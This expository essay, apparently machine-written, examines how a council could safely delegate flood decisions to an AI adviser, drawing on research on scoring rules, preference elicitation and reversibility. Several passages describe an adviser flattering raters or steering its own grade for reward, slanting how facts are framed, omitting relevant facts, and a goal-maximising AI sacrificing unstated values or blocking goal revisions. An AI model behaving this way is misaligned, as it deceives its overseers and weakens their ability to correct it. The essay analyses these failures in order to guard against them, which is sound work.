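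More flattery doesn't always earn higher marks. Naveed and Fain's most flattering version scored no better than the unmodified model, which already agreed with users often. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that replies seemed warmest when supportive but balanced, and usually less warm when openly flattering. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), many participants liked an agent that complimented them and acknowledged their views, but one said an agent that always agreed was like a "yes man". An adviser seeking high marks would therefore flatter in moderation, which is harder to notice.

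Warning raters about a chatbot's flattery may not stop it from influencing them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but did not reduce its effect on them.

Participants in these studies rated the chatbots soon after talking to them, before any advice could succeed or fail. The results therefore apply most directly to developers who train models on users' immediate reactions. A council that waits until Monday to rate the advice has better evidence, but the adviser could still influence the rating by spending the weekend telling councillors they had acted wisely. It would be safer for people who never talked to the adviser to judge how the weekend went, using hospital records and the gauge log.

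### How much influence over the grade is too much

Della Penna calculates how much influence an adviser can have over its own grade before honesty may stop being its best strategy. The calculation uses four quantities:

- The **margin** is the least that an adviser would lose in expected pay by being dishonest, if it had no influence over the grade.
- *D* is the most that it could gain outside its pay by steering the decision.
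- *L* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payments.
- *ε* is the largest difference between the probability of any grade, or set of grades, and what that probability would be under a reference procedure that the adviser's report can't influence.

Honesty is the adviser's best strategy if

margin > *D* + 2*Lε*.

The report may still influence the council's decision, since that is the purpose of advice. *ε* covers only the report's further effect on the grade once the council has decided.

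The factor of 2 is there because a distorted grade can both lower the reward for honesty and raise the reward for lying. Suppose an adviser earns £1 if it correctly predicts whether the grade will be high or low. A fair grader would give each grade half the time, but this one gives high grades 60 per cent of the time, so *ε* is 0.1. An adviser that says "low" expects 40p and one that says "high" expects 60p, so pandering to the bias gains 20p, which is 2*Lε*. If the grader were biased only when the adviser said "high", an adviser that said "low" would expect 50p and the gain would be 10p. Della Penna uses these two cases to show that no smaller factor would be safe in general.

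Suppose the council pays its adviser between £0 and £1,000, and honesty has a margin of £300. The adviser's developer also earns £100 if the town buys a barrier. The next table shows whether honesty is guaranteed with these payments, and whether it is guaranteed if the council doubles all its payments, which also doubles the margin.

| Influence on the grade, *ε* | *D* + 2*Lε* | Is a £300 margin enough? | *D* + 2*Lε* with doubled pay | Is a £600 margin enough? |
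|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | £200 | Yes | £300 | Yes |
| 0.12 | £340 | No | £580 | Yes |
| 0.20 | £500 | No | £900 | No |

Higher pay can outweigh the developer's £100, but it also raises the reward for manipulating the grade. In this example, no increase in pay can satisfy the condition if *ε* is 0.15 or more, because 2*Lε* then grows at least as fast as the margin. Higher pay also fails if the adviser's outside stake grows with the council's budget.

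Random audits work better. If the council replaces the usual grade with an independent one in a share *a* of cases, *ε* falls to (1 − *a*)*ε*. With the original payments, the council needs to audit slightly more than one case in six for an adviser with an influence of 0.12, and more than half of cases for an adviser with an influence of 0.20. The adviser must not be able to predict the audits or affect their likelihood.

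Cheng and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how large *ε* might be. In their live chats, flattery raised the average quality rating by about 0.46 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 8 per cent of the range. The ratings with and without flattery therefore differ by at least about 0.08 on the measure used for *ε*. A reference grade that did not depend on the reply would differ from at least one set of ratings by half that or more, so *ε* would be at least about 0.04. The true value could be much higher, because the average does not show how many individual ratings changed.

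To estimate *ε*, the council can change or remove the adviser's report, keep the decision and all other evidence fixed, and see whether the grades change. These tests can only give a lower bound on the report's influence. To get an upper bound, the council has to restrict how the grader works, for example by hiding the report from it or adding a controlled amount of random noise to the grade.

Asking the same language model to advise in one prompt and grade in another does not make the grade independent. The model can bring the same biases to both prompts, and Della Penna cites evidence that models used as judges favour text they recognise as their own. The bound also doesn't show that the grade measures what the council cares about.

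### Advisers with a stake in the decision

The developer's £100 from the barrier could be a problem even if the grade were perfectly independent. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows how an evaluator that knows the size of such a stake can cancel it.

In Boutilier's example, a mayor must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and asks a forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it. Suppose the mayor rents the hall when the forecast is above 40 per cent, the kickback is £20, and the forecaster's fee is £1,000 × (1 − Brier score).

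If the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 35 per cent but reports 41, the expected fee falls by £1,000 × 0.06² = £3.60, which is less than the kickback. With this fee, the forecaster gains by lying whenever the true probability is between about 26 and 40 per cent.

The mayor can prevent this by deducting £20 from the fee whenever the ceremony takes place in the hall. The forecaster's total then depends only on the proper score, whichever venue the mayor picks. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty the best strategy is a proper score minus the adviser's benefit from the decision. The mayor doesn't have to announce the 40 per cent threshold beforehand, as long as the forecaster can later check which venue the mayor chose. Keeping the threshold secret without making the deduction would weaken the incentive to lie but not remove it.

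If the mayor isn't sure how large the kickback is, the forecaster still has some incentive to lie. Boutilier proves that if the mayor knows each of the forecaster's possible benefits to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying. The limit falls to δ if the mayor estimates every benefit the same way, such as by always using the middle of the range. With a range of £10, the forecaster would never shift the forecast by more than 10 percentage points, because a bigger shift would cost the forecaster more than £10 in fees.

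A lie of that size can change the choice of venue only when the true probability is near 40 per cent, where the mayor is almost indifferent between the two venues. Boutilier therefore suggests a score that penalises errors most heavily near that threshold, but the mayor must state the threshold, at least privately, to design such a score.

The forecaster might also refuse to give a forecast. If the mayor would probably rent the hall anyway, the forecaster could earn more by staying silent and collecting the kickback than by accepting the reduced fee. To guarantee that the forecaster takes part whatever they expect, the mayor may have to pay as much as the largest difference the decision could make to them. Boutilier advises choosing experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests already match the decision-maker's.

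The mayor can score the rain forecast whichever venue hosts the ceremony. The council's outcome depends on what it does, so it would have to combine the deduction with shares in the project. It would pay its adviser according to the mark it gave the result, minus £100 if it bought the barrier. The council can learn about the developer's £100 from a sales contract, but a model may also favour some actions for reasons that aren't in any contract. To cancel those preferences, the council would have to put numbers on the adviser's values as well as on the outcome.

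## Deciding which preferences to state before delegating

Suppose the council wants to delegate the flood sirens to its adviser, which could then sound them at three in the morning without waking anyone for permission. Before the council can safely do this, it has to tell the adviser something about what matters, but usually much less than a full utility function. It can find out how much as follows:

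1. Write down the questions the adviser must always answer and the facts it must always mention.
2. Rule out every action that is worse than some other action on any values the council might hold.
3. Work out how the best choice among the remaining actions depends on the council's values, and say only enough to settle it.
4. List the actions that need a person's approval, starting with those nobody can undo.
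5. Tell the adviser to ask when its choice depends on something the council hasn't said.

### What the adviser must mention

An adviser can mislead the council without saying anything false. Suppose it recommends a flood barrier and truthfully reports that barriers kept two nearby towns dry, but doesn't mention that this one would push water onto the riverside campsite. Each of its forecasts could get an excellent Brier score. No scoring rule penalises an adviser for leaving out a forecast nobody asked for, so the council has to say beforehand that it cares about the campsite.

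In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested how an institution's aims affect the way language models present facts. They gave 12 models six true facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and asked for a short summary. One version of the instructions was neutral, and the other said that an institution wanted a particular result, such as more enrolments.

Across 160 scenarios, the institution's aim rarely changed which facts the models included. The balance between favourable and unfavourable facts shifted by at most 0.03, on a scale where leaving out one fact counts as 0.33. The models mostly changed the order and wording of the facts. For example, calling a maximum of $8,900 "just $8,900" keeps the figure but makes it sound small. On a scale from −1 to 1, the wording moved towards the institution's aim by 0.15 to 0.30, depending on the model.

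The council could run the same comparison on its adviser without saying whether it wants a barrier. But the comparison isn't fully value-neutral, because somebody has to decide which facts matter to the people affected and whether each counts for or against.

Asking the adviser to mention everything isn't a good solution either. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies algorithms that pick a few true facts to show a person with limited time. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes, readers did better with ten facts chosen for each home than with all 43, because some of the extra facts misled more than they helped.

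To choose the facts, the algorithm requires information about which losses the reader wants to avoid. Guo and Spiess mostly assume that the algorithm has the same objective as the reader, and note that one with a different objective could deceive people by leaving out the most relevant facts. The best selection also depends on whether readers ask themselves why they are seeing these facts and not others. A selection designed for readers who ask this can work arbitrarily badly for everyone else.

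### Which mistakes matter more

Let evacuating cost 1 and being caught in a flood cost *c*. Over the 100 days for which the council compared advisers A and B, following A meant 40 evacuations, and following B meant 4 evacuations and being caught in 6 floods. The total costs are

A: 40

B: 4 + 6*c*,

which are equal when *c* is 6. These formulas hold when *c* is between 4 and 16. Outside that range households respond differently to the forecasts, but A is still better for any *c* above 6 and B for any *c* between 1 and 6. The town therefore needs to say only whether being caught is more or less than six times as bad as evacuating.

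The town can't settle this with a value-neutral test. B has the better Brier score, but only because the score weights users' thresholds in a way that nobody in the town chose.

Manski (2026) makes the same point about doctors in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. A doctor's choice between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively depends on how bad the illness is relative to the treatment's side effects.

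Until someone specifies such a weighting, it can be impossible to say whether a user made a bad decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue this about experiments on how people use AI advice. In one of their examples, participants see a prediction of whether a flight will be delayed and decide whether to book it. The table shows two possible sets of payoffs.

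| Decision and result | Payoff, version 1 | Payoff, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Book, on time | $0.50 | $0 |
| Book, delayed | −$1.00 | −$0.50 |
| Don't book, on time | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Don't book, delayed | $0.80 | $0 |
| Don't book if the chance of delay is above | 36% | 50% |

A participant who refuses a flight with a 40 per cent chance of delay is right under version 1 and wrong under version 2. The researchers can't call the refusal a mistake unless they say which version applies.

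Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, and three of those did so only in some conditions. The other studies could still show that AI advice made people more accurate, but not that people had decided badly. But some decisions are mistakes under any reasonable payoffs. A household that evacuates when it is certain there will be no flood is worse off for leaving, whatever the value of *c*.

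### Choosing with an incomplete statement

The town may not be able to agree on a single figure for *c*, but a range is enough if the same choice is best throughout it. For example, if everyone agrees that being caught is between 8 and 20 times as bad as evacuating, the council should use A.

A ranking of outcomes can also settle some choices. Suppose the council has to choose between two plans and says only that a dry weekend at home is best, an evacuation is worse, and a flood with people at home is worst.

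| Plan | Dry weekend at home | Evacuation | Flood with people at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Plan 1 has a higher chance of the best outcome and a lower chance of the worst, so it is better under every utility function that fits the ranking. But the ranking isn't enough to decide whether to evacuate when the chance of a flood is 20 per cent, because that depends on how much worse a flood is than an evacuation.

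A veto, such as the council's refusal of any plan with more than a one in 1,000 chance of mass deaths, rules out some plans without comparing the rest. It is easy to state, but it may leave several plans or none. It also relies on forecasts of very rare events, and the council can hardly test those forecasts.

If the council's range for *c* includes 6, the council can use minimax regret. For each adviser, it works out the most the town could lose, across all values of *c* in the range, by choosing that adviser instead of the other. It then picks the adviser with the smaller maximum loss.

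| Cost of being caught, *c* | Total cost with A | Total cost with B | Regret if the town chose A | Regret if the town chose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 28 | 12 | 0 |
| 6 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 40 | 46 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 40 | 58 | 0 | 18 |

For a range of 3 to 7, the largest regret is 12 with A and 6 with B, so the council picks B. Under maximin, a more cautious rule based only on the worst total cost, the council would pick A, because 40 is less than 46. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) warn in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* that acting on the worst case can be too cautious when the range of possible utility functions is wide.

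The choice under minimax regret can also depend on the unit of cost. If *c* ranges from 3 to 9, the largest regrets are 12 with A and 18 with B, so the council picks A. If the council instead sets the cost of being caught at 1 and lets the cost of evacuating vary, each regret is divided by *c*. The largest regrets are then 3 with A and 2 with B, so it picks B. The council therefore has to make a value judgment about how to compare losses under different utility functions.

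The same rules can handle uncertainty about the facts. Manski studies cases where the data and credible assumptions give only a range for a policy's effects. He argues that planners should work with that range instead of pretending to know an exact figure.

### Asking people what they prefer

The council could choose between A and B by asking residents whether they would rather evacuate for certain or stay at home with a one in six chance of being caught in a flood. Anyone who would rather evacuate thinks being caught is more than six times as bad as evacuating.

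If the council doesn't yet know which decisions the adviser will face, it needs to learn more about the utility function. Chen and colleagues' method keeps every utility function that fits the answers so far. It finds the outcome whose utility is most uncertain, then offers a choice between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble, with the odds set so that the answer halves the uncertainty.

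Suppose a flood at home has a utility of 0, a dry weekend has a utility of 1, and evacuating has a utility between 0.5 and 1. Under this method, a person would choose between evacuating and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of a dry weekend and a 25 per cent chance of a flood. Someone who prefers to evacuate gives evacuating a utility of at least 0.75, the expected utility of the gamble. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeated questions of this kind identify the whole utility function for a single quantity such as money.

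People usually care about several things at once. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare policies for allocating donor hearts by their overall results, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after a transplant. Earlier studies often asked which of two patients should get priority. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that asking this confuses the goal with the means of achieving it, and that people should state the goal and let a computer find the best policy.

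Each participant needed to answer about 40 questions. The resulting utility function scores the current US policy at 66 per cent of what would have been possible with hindsight, and the researchers' policy at 95 per cent.

Forty questions were enough because the researchers assumed that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the results. They prove that without an assumption of this kind, the information needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of goals. The assumption is a claim about values, since it means that preventing one more death on the waiting list is always worth the same amount of equity or convenience. Some evidence supports it. When the researchers gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, none of the models predicted people's choices better than the weighted sum.

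### What the adviser may do without approval

The council also has to decide which actions the adviser may take alone. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that institutions approve rules instead of individual actions. The adviser acts freely within the rules, asks about borderline actions, and either refuses actions outside the rules or refers the decision to someone else. The more serious the action, the surer the adviser must be that the rules allow it. The council might let it send flood warnings at any time, require it to ask before closing the bridge, and forbid it from opening the sluice gates.

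No value-neutral test can set these boundaries. A good forecasting record shows that the adviser knows about rivers, but it doesn't show whether the adviser knows how much risk the council will accept to avoid waking someone.

Limits on irreversible actions seem more objective, since whether someone can undo an action looks like a question of fact. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five levels of reversibility. For an agent to undo an action exactly, it must meet three requirements:

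- It has a full record of how things were before.
- It already has the authority to restore them without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

The flood sirens don't meet the last requirement. The adviser can switch them off, but people will already have left their homes. By default, Waghmare and Sufi's software requests approval at the three levels where exact restoration isn't possible.

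Even these ratings involve judgment. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with the original rating in only 75 cases and chose a stricter one in 67. Some of the disagreements were about whether outside observers count and who could reverse the action. In another test, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased changes that someone else had made later. Whether that counts as undoing the mistake depends on whether the later changes matter.

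General limits on an AI's side effects have the same problem. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the researcher Victoria Krakovna said that probably no measure of an AI's impact could be both useful and independent of values. A rule against all large effects would stop the adviser from evacuating the town. To write a rule that allows evacuations but forbids flooding the farmland, someone has to decide which large effects are acceptable.

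### When the adviser should ask

An adviser should not ask a question if no answer would change what it does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states as a mathematical result that information has no value if it can't change the agent's beliefs, its authority or the value of its actions. If the town has said that being caught is 8 to 20 times as bad as evacuating, asking for the exact figure won't help the adviser choose between A and B.

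Suppose instead that *c* is equally likely to be 4 or 10. Following A gives a loss of 40 in either case. Following B gives a loss of 28 or 64, an average of 46, so an adviser that can't ask should follow A. An adviser that asks can follow B when *c* is 4 and A when *c* is 10, which lowers the average loss to 34. The answer is therefore worth 6, equivalent to avoiding six evacuations, and the adviser should ask if the question imposes a smaller loss than that on people. *Value of Information* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to ask the question with the highest expected net benefit, and to act once no question has a positive one.

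*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on household tasks with simulated users. The approach satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, with roughly a fifth as many questions.

In another test, on ambiguous questions, users could easily correct the assistant after it acted. By the method's calculation, asking first was therefore often unnecessary. Models that relied on general reasoning were worse at judging when to ask, and asked less often when told to reason harder. The council should therefore test when its adviser asks, rather than assume that longer reasoning will improve this judgement.

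Answering questions also takes people's attention away from other work. *When Should AI Agents Ask? (2026)* considers several tasks that depend on the same person. If the agent can look something up for itself, that person has more time for the other tasks. On the night of a flood, for example, the duty officer may have to deal with the hospital, the bridge and the sirens.

The adviser must also ask for the right thing. *DelegationBench* (2026) distinguishes asking for permission ("May I close the bridge?") from asking for a missing fact ("Which school is the shelter?"). The benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in only one respect, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. The council could write similar pairs to check that its adviser asks before irreversible actions but not before harmless ones.

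### Goals that leave something out

Ranges, rankings and vetoes help the council choose between actions or rule some out. An incomplete statement of preferences is more dangerous if the adviser treats it as a goal to maximise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several features of the world and an AI whose goal includes only some of them. The person prefers more of each feature, each has a minimum level, and limited resources force trade-offs between them.

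"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if an AI settles on a final state while fully maximising its goal, every feature left out of that goal ends up at its minimum. If such a feature were above its minimum, the AI could take resources from it and use them to increase a feature that the goal includes.

One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The stated goal includes only revenue and engagement quality. In the table, the starting levels are invented and no feature can fall below zero.

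| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Stated goal | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The stated goal improves throughout. Total value also improves at first, then falls below where it started.

The loss is limited here because the omitted features can't go below zero. Under two conditions, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that total value eventually falls below any level, however low. The minimum of an omitted feature must be low enough, and any state of the world that is too extreme must be either physically impossible or bad for the person. The second condition is usually met when each feature has diminishing returns. The theorem also assumes that the goal never changes and that the AI pursues it to the limit. An AI that stopped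 partway could do a lot of good with an incomplete goal.

One solution is to make the AI keep every feature omitted from its goal constant, so that any improvement in the stated goal is a real improvement. But this is difficult when nobody has listed the omitted features. Another solution is to keep revising the goal to include the features that currently matter most. Suppose that at the start, a small amount of resources adds seven times as much value when spent on revenue as on well-being. Once it adds the same value wherever it is spent, the designers should stop the AI or change its goal. Revising the goal works only if the AI doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't prevent the revisions.

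Even a complete goal can fail if it rewards the wrong things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends (2025)* describes an example in which a small reward for an intermediate step makes it best for the AI to stay at that step and never pursue the real goal. An adviser given a small reward for each day of flood readiness might keep the town on permanent alert.

### Does delegation always require a stated preference?

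The argument that the council must say something about its values before delegating runs as follows:

1. An adviser with delegated authority acts without a separate human choice.
2. In some of its decisions, the best action depends on what the council values.
3. In those decisions, any method of choosing suits some possible values better than others.
4. A value-neutral test gives the same result whatever the council values, so it can't show that the adviser's method suits this council.
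5. Delegation is safe only if the council has good reason to believe that the method suits it.
6. The council must therefore provide some information about its values before it can safely delegate those decisions.

Without any information about the council's values, nobody would have had a good reason to expect delegation to turn out well, though it would if the adviser happened to share those values.

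One objection to the second premise is that the council's values often make no difference. When the council combined the forecasts of A and B, the chance of a flood was zero on 60 days and 100 per cent on 4 days. Everyone should stay at home on the 60 days, and anyone who would rather evacuate than be caught should leave on the 4, so the adviser could handle these 64 days knowing almost nothing about the town's values. On the other 36 days, the chance of a flood was one in six, so the best action depends on whether being caught is more than six times as bad as evacuating. Better forecasts can reduce the number of days when values matter, but combining these two still left 36.

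Another objection is that people can choose among forecasts without stating any preferences, as Hudson proposes. But then the council hasn't delegated the choice, and someone has to be awake to make it, even at three in the morning. The council could choose in advance between forecasts for typical nights and have the adviser follow those choices, but the choices would then serve as stated preferences.

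A third objection is that the adviser could learn the council's values from its behaviour. Suppose the records show that past councils evacuated whenever the chance of a flood was above 20 per cent. This fits two explanations. If the councils chose well, being caught in a flood must be five times as bad as evacuating, and B is the better adviser. But if they were habitually slow and should have evacuated at 10 per cent, being caught is ten times as bad, and A is better.

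Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They separate a person's goals from their planner, the process that turns goals into actions. Any goals are compatible with any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. For example, the council might want floods to trap people but be so bad at getting what it wants that it keeps rescuing them. More observations don't help, because the result holds even if the adviser can predict everything the council will do.

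Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. If an explanation fits the council's behaviour, so does one that reverses both the goals and the planner, and it is almost as simple. Another simple explanation is that the council's only goal at each moment was to do exactly what it did. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally than in the rest of their case and as a conjecture, that a realistic account of people's goals and biases is much more complicated than these explanations.

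They conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely or which behaviour counts as roughly rational. People must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. The objection therefore partly succeeds. The council might not have to state how bad a flood is if it tells the adviser how to interpret its record, for example by saying that past councils usually evacuated too late.

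Statements are also behaviour. When the council says that being caught is more than six times as bad as evacuating, the adviser still has to assume that councillors mean what they say and have thought about it.
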